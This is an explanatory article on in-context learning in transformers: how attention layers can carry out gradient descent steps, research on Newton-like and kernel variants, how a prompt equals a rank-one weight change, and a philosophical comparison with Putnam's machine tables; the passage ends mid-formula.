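# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent, and the line between a model's parameters and its context

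## Weights, context and the usual division between rule and state

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples or instructions in its input while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. A user can show a model three misspelt words with their corrections, add a fourth misspelt word, and get its correction back. The weights are usually described as a rule, and the input as the material that the rule works on.

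Research since 2022 has raised doubts about that description. Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, can process a prompt's examples with computations that match steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for changing weights. A prompt's effect on any one prediction can also be written exactly as a change of weights. Whether either result moves the line between rule and material depends on what the weights and the context each do.

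### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *context* is the tokens that come before the prediction, which may include instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. The *query* is the input the model must answer after reading the context, such as the fourth misspelt word.

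The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns any input into an output. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, has 175 billion weights and 96 layers. The model first converts each token into a vector, which in GPT-3 is a list of 12,288 numbers. Each layer then updates all the vectors in two steps.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector $e$ into a query vector $q = W_Q e$, a key $k = W_K e$ and a value $v = W_V e$. (Every token has a query vector. It is a different thing from the query that the model must answer.) The result for the token at position $t$ is a weighted average of values:

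$$\text{Attention}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ gives a score for each earlier token, and the exponentials convert the scores into shares that add up to one, an operation called softmax. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 would get shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. The sum stops at position $t$, so no token uses information from later tokens. A layer runs many such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds the combined result to the token's existing vector.

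The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the same for every text. The attention shares behave like connection strengths between tokens, but the model computes them from each text and does not keep them afterwards.

The second step is a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward network. In the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it has the form

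$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

with $x$ as a column vector. Each layer has its own $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and applies them separately and identically at every position. The inner list of numbers is typically four times as long as the token's vector, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), which puts roughly two-thirds of a standard layer's weights in the MLP. Since an MLP handles each position alone, the context can influence the answer to a query only through attention.

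After the last layer, one more matrix and a softmax turn the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. This run from input to output is called a *forward pass*, and it does not change an ordinary transformer's weights. The software produces a paragraph by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again.

Later tokens never alter the vectors of earlier ones, so the software can store the keys and values it has already computed and calculate them only for each new token. This store, called the *key-value cache*, saves time without changing the predictions, apart from rounding. For GPT-3 it holds 96 layers × 2 vectors × 12,288 numbers, or about 2.4 million numbers, per token of context, and nearly 5 billion for a full window of 2,048 tokens. The cache depends on the weights, so the same text run through a different model gives a different cache.

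### Changing the weights, or only the prompt

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. *Gradient descent* lowers it by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla_W L(W)$$

The gradient $\nabla_W L$ gives the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The simplest useful case is a linear model that predicts $y$ as $Wx$. For $N$ examples, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, use the squared-error loss. If $r_i = y_i - W x_i$ is the error on example $i$, the target minus the prediction, then the loss and the change of weights from one step are

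$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

Each example contributes its error times its input to the weight update. Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the single weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The errors are 3 and 6, so the average of error times input is (3 × 1 + 6 × 2)/2 = 7.5. The weight rises by a tenth of that, to 0.75, and the prediction for a new input of 4 rises from 0 to 3. Further steps move the weight towards 3 and the prediction towards 12, which is correct if the pattern in the examples holds.

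The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. The weights number in the billions and engineers use refined versions of the update, but the principle is the same as in the one-weight example. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the same general kind on new data, often for one task. It changes the stored weights, and the changed weights apply to every later input.

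In-context learning leaves the stored weights alone. The idea became prominent with GPT-3, when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how much of the work of fine-tuning a prompt could do. One of their simpler tasks was to strip stray symbols out of a word. A prompt for it might read:

```
Remove the extra symbols.
ri%ver -> river
la.nt#ern -> lantern
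wi!nd&ow ->
```

The first three lines are context and the last is the query. A model that continues with "window" has done the task without any training on this prompt. Brown and colleagues called a prompt with several worked examples *few-shot*, one with a single example *one-shot*, and one with an instruction alone *zero-shot*. Their few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Current models have far larger windows. They wrote that fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

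Accuracy on the symbol task rose with the number of examples, and rose further when the prompt also included an instruction. Larger models gained more from the same examples. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. These are learning curves in an unusual sense, because the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout.

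Researchers disagree about how much of this should be called learning. Brown and colleagues took no position on whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. The Gradient's review of the early research, *In-Context Learning, In Context*, describes findings that support different answers. Sewon Min and colleagues found that, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, examples with random labels helped about as much as examples with correct ones, which suggests that the prompt mainly calls up an ability the model already had. Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in their examples and found that large models followed the reversed labels, contrary to what they had learned in training, while small models did not. It is therefore safer to define in-context learning only as an improvement in task performance that is caused by material in the context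 and involves no change to the stored weights.

### Machine tables and states

Treating weights as a rule and context as a state has a precedent in the theory of computation. Alan Turing's abstract computer of 1936 has three separate parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes it. A tape holds symbols, a processor is always in one of finitely many states, and an unchanging *machine table* determines what the processor does next, given its state and the symbol in front of it.

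The philosopher Ned Block's *What is functionalism?* (1996) describes a machine with two states, S1 and S2, and one possible input, a "1". In S1, a "1" makes it output "Odd" and go to S2. In S2, a "1" makes it output "Even" and go back to S1. Starting in S1, the machine is in S2 after five inputs and in S1 after six. The table of rules for tracking odd and even stays the same throughout, and only the state changes to record whether the count so far is odd or even.

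Block then asks what S1 is. It might be the position of a gear in one machine and a voltage in another, so no single physical description fits every case. S1 is whatever condition has the role of responding to a "1" by producing "Odd" and moving to a second condition, which leads back to the first.

Hilary Putnam had proposed in the 1960s that mental states are like this. Pain, on the view that became known as *machine-state functionalism*, is a state that an organism is in by virtue of how that state connects inputs, outputs and other states, whatever the organism consists of. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used a *probabilistic automaton*, whose table gives probabilities for the next state and for the outputs where Turing's gives a single result. Taking over the apparatus does not commit anyone to the view that a language model has a mind. It fits a language model closely:

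| Putnam's automaton | A language model |
|---|---|
| Machine table | The frozen weights, together with the program that runs them |
| Input | The token that arrives next |
| State | The context so far, or the key-value cache that stands in for it |
| Change of state | The new token's keys and values join the cache |
| Output | Probabilities for the following token |

This table is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, the number of possible full windows has more than 9,600 digits. The weights provide a compact way to compute any entry. The state is the entire cache. A single piece of information in the prompt, such as a customer's name, is only a component of that state, whereas S1 in Block's machine has no components.

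Producing the right outputs on one occasion is also not enough for a system to have a table. Block gives the example of a bucket of water. Someone who shouts "one" at it twice can afterwards label its physical condition at the first shout S1 and its condition at the second S2, and the record will fit the table. But the bucket is not a parity detector, because a parity detector would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Similarly, a change of weights that reproduces a model's answer to one query need not reproduce the model's rule for answering queries.

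### A rule that also holds knowledge

A weakness of the mapping is that Block's table contains nothing about the particular inputs the machine has received, while a language model's weights contain a great deal about its training text. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with no documents to consult. It got 64.3% right when given only an instruction and the question, and 71.2% when the prompt also included a few example questions and answers. Almost all of that knowledge must have come from the weights, which therefore look like a store of information as well as a rule for handling it.

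The same information can often go in either the weights or the context. A firm that has moved offices can put its new address in the prompt, or fine-tune the model until it gives that address without having it in the prompt. On the mapping above, the prompt puts the machine in a new state, while fine-tuning replaces it with a different machine. It is strange for the mapping to separate the two methods so sharply when both supply the same address.

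Philosophers faced a version of this problem with belief long before language models existed. A person holds a *dispositional* belief even when not thinking about it, and it shows in how the person would judge and act. An *occurrent* belief is active in current thought. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely comes to mind.

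Machine states fit occurrent psychological states better than dispositional ones. Block and Fodor (1972) argued in *What Psychological States are Not* that every state in a machine's table is one the machine can be in at some time, so if each dispositional belief were a table state, each would also have to be a possible occurrent state. They thought this was wrong for many attitudes, since a person can be speaking French at this moment, but there is no matching activity of "believing that P". They noted that a belief might instead correspond to some abstract property of the whole table. In their deliberately far-fetched example, an organism believes the sun is 93,000,000 miles away if and only if the first n columns of its table contain only odd integers. They pointed out that accepting this alternative means giving up the claim that every psychological state is a machine state.

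Block and Fodor's imagined case is close to the ordinary situation of a language model, where a fact about the sun is encoded in the settings of billions of weights. That does not settle whether the model *believes* anything, and some philosophers look for an AI system's beliefs elsewhere. In *AI Wellbeing*, for example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) locate them in the written memories that a language agent stores and rereads.

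The theory of computation does not guarantee that there is only one place to draw the line between rule and state. Turing proved that there is a universal machine, which takes a coded copy of another machine's table as input and then behaves as that machine would. The table is a rule for the original machine and data for the universal one. Putnam also defined tables and states only relative to a description of a system, and remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Anyone who treats the weights as the rule and the context as the state therefore needs a reason to prefer that description. The obvious reason is practical, because a company trains the weights once and runs them unchanged through millions of conversations, each with its own context.

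There are now three competing views of how a model's weights relate to its context. The first is that a prompt is a temporary change to the weights, so that a model with a prompt amounts to a slightly different model without one. The second is the traditional view that the weights are a fixed rule and the context is the state the rule acts on. The third is that parameters and context differ only in degree, such as in how long they last and how widely they apply.

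## How an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues showed algebraically that an attention layer with fixed weights can take a list of examples and make the same prediction that a linear model would make after one step of gradient descent on them. All three views have to account for this result. They then trained small transformers on linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. The trained weights were almost the same as the ones they had worked out by hand.

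Proofs show that a transformer can implement gradient descent. Proofs and experiments together show that training a transformer on regression problems leads it to implement gradient descent or a faster related algorithm. None of this work used a model trained on ordinary text, so it leaves open whether a language model does the same when it reads a prompt.

### The same sum in a different order

One gradient step changes the weights of the linear model $Wx$ by $\Delta W$, which is $\eta/N$ times the sum of each error $r_i$ times its input $x_i$. Suppose the context holds the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the single weight $w$ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. The errors are 2 and 4, so the weight changes by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. Both pairs fit the rule $y = 2x$, so the correct output for an input of 3 is 6. The step moves the model's prediction for that input from 0 to 3, which is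 halfway to the correct output.

A transformer cannot copy this procedure directly, because a forward pass leaves its weights alone. What a forward pass does change is the tokens' vectors. von Oswald and colleagues therefore moved the update from the weights to the data:

$$L(W + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert y_i - (W + \Delta W)x_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert (y_i - \Delta W x_i) - W x_i \rVert^2$$

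The last expression is the loss of the old weights with $\Delta W x_i$ subtracted from each target. In the example, the targets fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The loss drops from 5 to 1.25 whether the weight rises to 1 with the original targets or stays at 0 with the reduced ones.

An attention layer can make this change to the targets if each token packs an input and its target together, as $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The layer in the construction is *linear* attention, which uses the scores between tokens as they are, without a softmax. It updates token $j$ by

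$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i v_i\, (k_i \cdot q_j)$$

where $P$ is one more weight matrix, which projects the result back into the token's vector. von Oswald and colleagues chose the matrices as follows:

- The key and query matrices copy out the input $x$ and set everything else to zero, so the score between two tokens is $x_i \cdot x_j$.
- The value matrix computes $W_0 x_i - y_i$, which is the error with its sign reversed, and puts it in the target's place. $W_0$ is the linear model's starting weight, and it sits inside the transformer's own fixed weights.
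- The projection multiplies by $\eta/N$.

With these choices the inputs stay the same and each target changes by exactly the right amount:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j) = y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

The two methods give the same result because $(\sum_i r_i x_i^{\top})\,x_j$ equals $\sum_i r_i\,(x_i^{\top} x_j)$. Gradient descent adds up the products of error and input to get a weight change, then multiplies that change by the new input. Attention takes the inner product of the new input with each example's input, then adds up the errors, weighting each one by its inner product.

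The query goes through the same update. Its target is unknown, so its token starts with $-W_0 x$ in the target's place, which is 0 when $W_0$ is 0. The layer turns this into $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$, and flipping the sign gives the prediction. In the numerical example, the query's input of 3 has attention scores of 3 and 6 with the two context examples, so the prediction is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. Gradient descent gives the same answer, but the layer never computes the new weight of 1.

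That layer also changed the examples' targets to 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights therefore adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A linear model would make the same prediction after a second gradient step, which would bring its weight to 1.5.

| Layers | Targets left on the examples | Weight after as many gradient steps | Prediction for $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
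| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The targets end up holding the part of each example that the implied weight does not yet explain. The arithmetic works only if the query supplies no key and value of its own, so the construction leaves it out of the sum. Many other settings of the matrices give the same outputs. For example, one can double the product of the projection and value matrices and halve the product of the key and query matrices.

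Before von Oswald and colleagues' paper, Imanol Schlag and colleagues had linked linear attention to fast weights, which are connection strengths that a network rewrites as it reads. At about the same time as von Oswald and colleagues, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved by a longer route that a transformer with softmax attention and MLPs can take a gradient step. They showed that single layers can copy, multiply, divide and add parts of the tokens' vectors, and chained these operations into a gradient step on one example. They chained them differently to carry out ridge regression, an exact method of fitting a linear model that penalises large weights. For inputs of $d$ numbers, the length of the vectors must grow in proportion to $d$ for the gradient step and $d^2$ for ridge regression.

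### What training on regression problems produces

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues had already devised a way to study what training does find in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They drew a random function for each prompt, listed some inputs with their outputs, and trained a standard transformer from scratch to predict the output for a new input. On new linear functions, the trained model was about as accurate as least squares, the best available estimator for the problem. Other models trained this way matched or beat specialised algorithms on decision trees and small neural networks. These results measured how well the models predicted, but gave little evidence of how they did it.

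Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on similar tasks and compared it with their construction. Each task had its own random weights and ten noiseless examples, each pairing an input of ten numbers between −1 and 1 with a single output number. Every training step used 2,048 new tasks and minimized only the squared error on the query. The baseline was one step of gradient descent from a weight of zero, with the learning rate that worked best on average over 10,000 tasks.

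The trained layer had the same loss as the gradient step. On 10,000 new tasks, the two also made almost the same predictions, and those predictions changed in almost the same way when the query's input changed. This response to the input shows the linear model that the layer is in effect using. Two methods can agree on all this and still compute their answers differently, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for the arbitrary scale, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two also had the same loss.

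The two methods also lost accuracy by the same amount when the inputs were larger than any in training. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times, with each update cut to three-quarters of its size, its error fell at the same rate as that of repeated gradient descent. The match depended on variety in the training data. A layer trained repeatedly on a small fixed set of tasks did not match gradient descent, and the agreement became almost perfect only with more than about 2,000 tasks.

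There is a mathematical reason why training ends up there. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that with one layer of linear attention and random linear tasks, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a layer that takes a single gradient step. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, with a variance of 1, the best learning rate for $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each is

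$$\eta^* = \frac{n}{n + d + 1}$$

With ten examples of ten numbers this is about 0.48, and with a thousand examples it is about 0.99. The optimal layer therefore takes a smaller step when there are fewer examples. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best step is *preconditioned*, meaning that its size depends on the direction.

Ahn and colleagues also describe two proofs that appeared shortly after the first version of their own. Arvind Mahankali and colleagues found the optimum for one layer under a different data distribution. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient-based training reaches the optimum, which its existence alone does not guarantee because training can get stuck elsewhere. Training a single layer of linear attention on regression therefore provably results in a layer that carries out gradient descent.

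### Deeper models and faster methods

Models with more layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they named GD++ described these models well. At each layer it changes the inputs as well as the targets:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^{\top})\, x_j$$

Here $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the example inputs, and $\gamma$ is a small number learned in training. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in one direction than in another, because a learning rate low enough for the sharply curved direction makes little progress in the other. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the curvature more even. For example, with $\gamma$ at 0.05, a curvature of 10 drops to 2.5 and a curvature of 1 drops to about 0.9, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to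 less than 3.

The evidence for GD++ is strongest for a model that applied one layer twice, because both its behaviour and its weights matched GD++. For a model with five separate layers, the predictions matched almost perfectly once the researchers had tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. However, averaging that model's weights with the constructed ones usually raised the loss, so the evidence for five layers is mainly behavioural. Ahn and colleagues later gave GD++ some theoretical support by proving that, when the inputs vary equally in all directions, it is a *critical point* of the training loss, where the gradient is zero and training can stop. In their experiments with three layers, the loss at that point was close to zero, which suggests but does not prove that no better setting exists.

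Akyürek and colleagues trained models much closer to the usual design, with softmax attention and MLPs, and found that the method that best described their predictions depended on the number of layers. One-layer models were closer to a single gradient step than to the other methods tested, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more matched least squares. When noise was added to the examples, a large model's predictions followed ridge regression with exactly the penalty that is optimal in Bayesian terms for that amount of noise.

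They also looked for the linear model's weights inside a trained transformer. They froze the transformer and trained a small separate network, called a *probe*, to recover quantities from its internal vectors. The probe could recover the sum of each input times its target around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector around layer 12, which is the order in which one would compute them by hand. The transformer seems to hold something like a weight vector among its activations, though in a form that a simple linear probe could not read well, whereas the layer in von Oswald's construction never computes a new weight. They called their evidence preliminary.

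Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) posed the strongest challenge to the gradient-descent account in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a 12-layer model with softmax attention on inputs of 20 numbers, with up to 40 examples. They then retrained only its final readout at each layer to measure the prediction's accuracy at that depth. The predictions improved much faster across layers than they would have if each layer took one step of gradient descent. They improved at about the rate of *Iterative Newton's method*, with each middle layer making as much progress as three Newton iterations.

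In the running example, the exact weight is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, or 10/5. Iterative Newton's method avoids the division by improving an estimate $m$ of 1/5, replacing $m$ with $2m - 5m^2$ each time. Starting from $m = 0.1$, which gives a weight of 1, three iterations bring the weight to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent takes seven steps to get from 1 to 1.992, and the gap between the two methods widens as the required accuracy increases.

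Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder, using inputs whose variance was 100 times as great in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could carry out at one step per layer. The transformer's answers were still close to those of 21 Newton iterations. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations with $k + 8$ layers.

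Another fast algorithm, BFGS, fitted the model's progress in much the same way, so Fu and colleagues said only that transformers implement "some second-order method", meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. This differs less from von Oswald and colleagues' account than it first appears to, because GD++ also corrects for curvature. Fu and colleagues also note that Max Vladymyrov and others later found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Iterative Newton and reaches its speed. Plain gradient descent accurately describes one linear layer. Deeper models refine an answer step by step as an optimiser does, but each layer doesn't correspond to one ordinary gradient step.

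### Closer to a real transformer

The original construction differs from a working language model in three obvious ways. It has no softmax, it combines each input and its target in a single token, and it comes from training only on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed the first two restrictions themselves.

A single head of softmax attention could not match the gradient step. For small scores, the exponential of $s$ is close to $1 + s$, so softmax attention behaves roughly like linear attention with an unwanted constant added. A second head can subtract the constant. When the researchers trained a layer with two heads, its weights showed this kind of cancellation, and its predictions came much closer to gradient descent, though still slightly worse. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also reduced accuracy and agreement with gradient descent.

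In a further experiment, a two-layer model received inputs and targets as separate tokens instead of packed together. During training, the first layer began to copy each target into the token of the input before it, and shortly afterwards the model's accuracy jumped to that of one gradient step. One layer was preparing the data and the other was carrying out the step. Training took about ten times as long and succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax. Softmax interferes with the gradient step, but it appears to help with the copying that must come first.

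An attention layer can also handle nonlinear problems if an MLP comes before it. The MLP can turn each input into a richer set of features, and attention can then take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. In a test on sine curves with random amplitudes and phases, given ten points from each curve, such a transformer produced almost the same curves as a small neural network whose last layer had received one gradient step.

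More recent work takes softmax as its starting point. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification, where the output is one of several classes, as it is for a language model choosing the next token. They showed that a softmax layer can take one step of *kernel* gradient descent. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs. Starting from no preference among the classes, one step of the kernel method gives each class a score equal to

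$$\text{score}_c = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = c} k(x_i, x)$$

which is the total similarity between the query $x$ and the examples of class $c$, times a constant. If all inputs have length 1, the exponentials in softmax attention are the same as a widely used kernel, the Gaussian, up to a constant factor. The softmax also divides by the total similarity to all the examples. Similarities of 6 and 2 therefore give the same shares, 0.75 and 0.25, as similarities of 3 and 1. In gradient-descent terms this is a learning rate that adapts to the context and gets smaller when many examples lie near the query.

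A trained layer did almost exactly this on contexts of 100 examples in five classes. Two numbers were enough to describe it, the learning rate and how quickly similarity fades with distance. It also beat linear attention, which tended to make errors on classes that occupied a small region, because many fairly close examples of another class could outweigh a few very close ones. In some runs, the layer instead attended most to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their classes. The experiments used one layer with one head and no MLP.

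The formula for the class scores is a sum of labels weighted by similarity. This sum is a gradient step from zero, but it is also a vote among the examples, which statisticians call kernel smoothing and which can be described without a model's weights or gradients. This leaves open whether computing it counts as learning. von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that the two descriptions are equivalent for a single layer. They argued that the voting description no longer fits when there are more layers, because each layer then works on targets that earlier layers have already corrected. The targets in the table shrink for this reason, whereas a plain vote would use the original targets of 2 and 4 every time.

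Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, extended the exact result to many layers of softmax attention. Their task has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the model has to output a weight vector $\theta$ that separates them. Each example is the vector $z_i = y_i x_i$, and a separate token holds the current $\theta$. The loss is the sum of $\exp(-\theta \cdot z_i)$, which is large when $\theta$ puts examples on the wrong side. Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss itself gives

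$$\frac{\nabla L}{L} = -\sum_i \frac{\exp(-\theta \cdot z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\theta \cdot z_j)}\; z_i$$

The fractions are a softmax, so each layer can take one exact step of this *normalised* gradient descent without a small-score approximation or a second head. Zhang and Cao also proved that a single layer trained to copy one step of ordinary gradient descent converges to the normalised version. They then ran that layer in a loop to get a deep model.

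When standard models with several softmax heads are trained on regression from random starting weights, they also appear to develop attention patterns that approximate a corrected form of gradient descent, according to a survey of the theory in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026). The softmax is therefore no longer a serious objection to the claim that a transformer can implement gradient descent or that regression training can produce it.

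### Writing the steps into the context

In all of these models, the number of layers limits the number of steps. *Chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate results before its answer, removes this limit because the network runs again for each new token. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) analyzes this effect in one layer of linear attention. The model had to output the weight vector used to generate the examples, whereas models in earlier studies mostly had to make a prediction about a new input.

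If the layer must answer without intermediate steps, the best it can do is a single gradient step, and the optimal learning rate is again $n/(n + d + 1)$. This leaves a large error when examples are scarce. With 20 examples of 10 numbers each, the paper's formula gives an average loss of about 1.8 for the best single step, compared with 5 for an answer of all zeros. With chain of thought, the model adds its improved weight vector to the context as a new token, then processes the whole context again to improve the vector further. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a learning rate of 0.2, the successive weights would be 1, 1.5 and 1.75. In the experiments, the loss came close to zero with ten intermediate steps and kept falling as the number of steps rose to 40.

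Huang and colleagues also proved that gradient-based training finds this solution if the model's weights start in a suitable form. But the training data contained the correct weight vector after every step, which the researchers computed by gradient descent, so the model learned a procedure it had been shown. This is weaker evidence that models naturally tend towards gradient descent than the results of von Oswald and colleagues, whose training data contained only the final answers.

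The vector the chain-of-thought model writes down is both a parameter of the linear model and part of the transformer's context, which makes it hard to sort the model's numbers into parameters and context. The transformer's own weights stay fixed and determine how it improves the vector.

All the work in this line still trains models only on regression or classification problems. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that language models learn from their prompts in a similar way, but they expected their findings to explain only part of a more complicated process. A model trained only on regression problems has nothing else to learn, whereas a language model learns from text that rarely contains neat lists of inputs and targets, and few of its prompts have an obvious loss to reduce. For example, when GPT-3 is prompted to turn "wi!nd&ow" into "window", it is not clear what the vectors $x$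 and $y$ would be, or which layers would carry out a gradient step.

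## The view that a prompt is a temporary change of the weights

The constructions for regression work only when the prompt is a list of inputs and targets. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Learning without training* by proving that the context, whatever text it contains, affects a single prediction exactly as a particular change to the MLP weights would.

A model with a prompt therefore makes the same prediction as a slightly different model without one. People who hold the first of the three views take this equivalence literally. They say that a prompt changes the weights while it is present, and that fine-tuning changes them until someone trains the model again. Damai Dai and colleagues had already called in-context learning implicit fine-tuning, but their formal argument covered only linear attention.

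### Trading context for weights

The proof needs two facts about a transformer block: the attention layer produces a vector for the query's last token, and the MLP begins by multiplying that vector by a weight matrix $W$ ($W_1$ in the MLP formula given earlier). Suppose attention produces $a$ when the input is the query alone, and $a + \delta$ when the context comes before the query. The shift $\delta$ is everything the context contributes at this point.

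With the context, the MLP computes $W(a + \delta) = Wa + W\delta$. Without it, the MLP computes only $Wa$. To make up the difference, a change of weights $\Delta W$ must give $W\delta$ when it multiplies $a$. This one does:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the weight change by $a$ produces $a^{\top}a$ in the numerator, which equals $\lVert a \rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator, leaving $W\delta$. The rest of the MLP depends only on this first product, so its output is also the same. The formula works whenever $a$ is not zero.

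For example, let $a = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original weights multiplied by (1, 1) with the context give (2, 1), the same result as the changed weights multiplied by (1, 0) without the context.

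The change is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a *rank-one* matrix, a very restricted kind of change. In GPT-3, $W$ has 49,152 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 604 million entries, but 61,440 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it.

Many other changes would also work. In the example, the top row of $\Delta W$ could be (0, 5) and the bottom row (1, 7), because the second column has no effect when the input is (1, 0). The June 2026 version of Dherin and colleagues' paper proves that their formula gives the smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared entries. Each row of $\Delta W$ is the sum of a part that points along $a$ and a part at right angles to it. The required output fixes the first part. The second part doesn't affect the output for $a$, so the smallest change sets it to zero. The new weights therefore give the same output as the old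 ones for any vector at right angles to $a$.

The change depends on $a$ and therefore on the query. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, wrote such an update permanently into a small model. The model then reached about 13% accuracy, compared with 89% with the prompt.

The theorem also applies when only part of the text moves into the weights. In the prompt for removing stray symbols, the instruction and the two worked examples could become a change of weights while all of "wi!nd&ow ->" stays as text. The vector $a$ is then attention's output on the remaining text.

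### From one block to a whole network

In a real transformer block, a *skip connection* adds the MLP's input to its output, so the context's shift reaches the end of the block by two routes. The change to $W$ accounts for the route through the MLP. To account for the skip connection, Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the MLP's final bias, $b_2$. In the example, the MLP's input is (1, 1) with the context and (1, 0) without it, so the bias rises by (0, 1). They point out that this change to the bias is equivalent to adding a *task vector*, a direction in the model's activations that carries the task shown by a prompt's examples.

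The result for one block extends to a stack of them. The query's last token enters the first block as the same vector with or without a context. Once the first block's parameters are changed, its output for that token without the context matches the original block's output with it. The second block therefore receives the same vector in both cases, so the same formula applies there, and so on through the last block. However, finding the changes requires running the original model on the full context and recording the vectors each block produces, so the procedure describes the context's effect without saving the computation needed to process it.

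*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the single-block theorem to every token position, to later blocks and to the layer normalisation used in practice. The paper also confirms the extended theorem on a five-layer regression model.

The change can also go in the attention layer. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives an exact identity for the key-value cache. In its simplest form, for a token with query vector $u$, the identity rewrites the sum of values in softmax attention, before the division by a total, as

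$$\sum_i e^{u \cdot k_i}\, v_i = \sum_i v_i + \Big[\sum_i \varphi(u \cdot k_i)\, v_i k_i^{\top}\Big] u, \qquad \varphi(s) = \frac{e^s - 1}{s}$$

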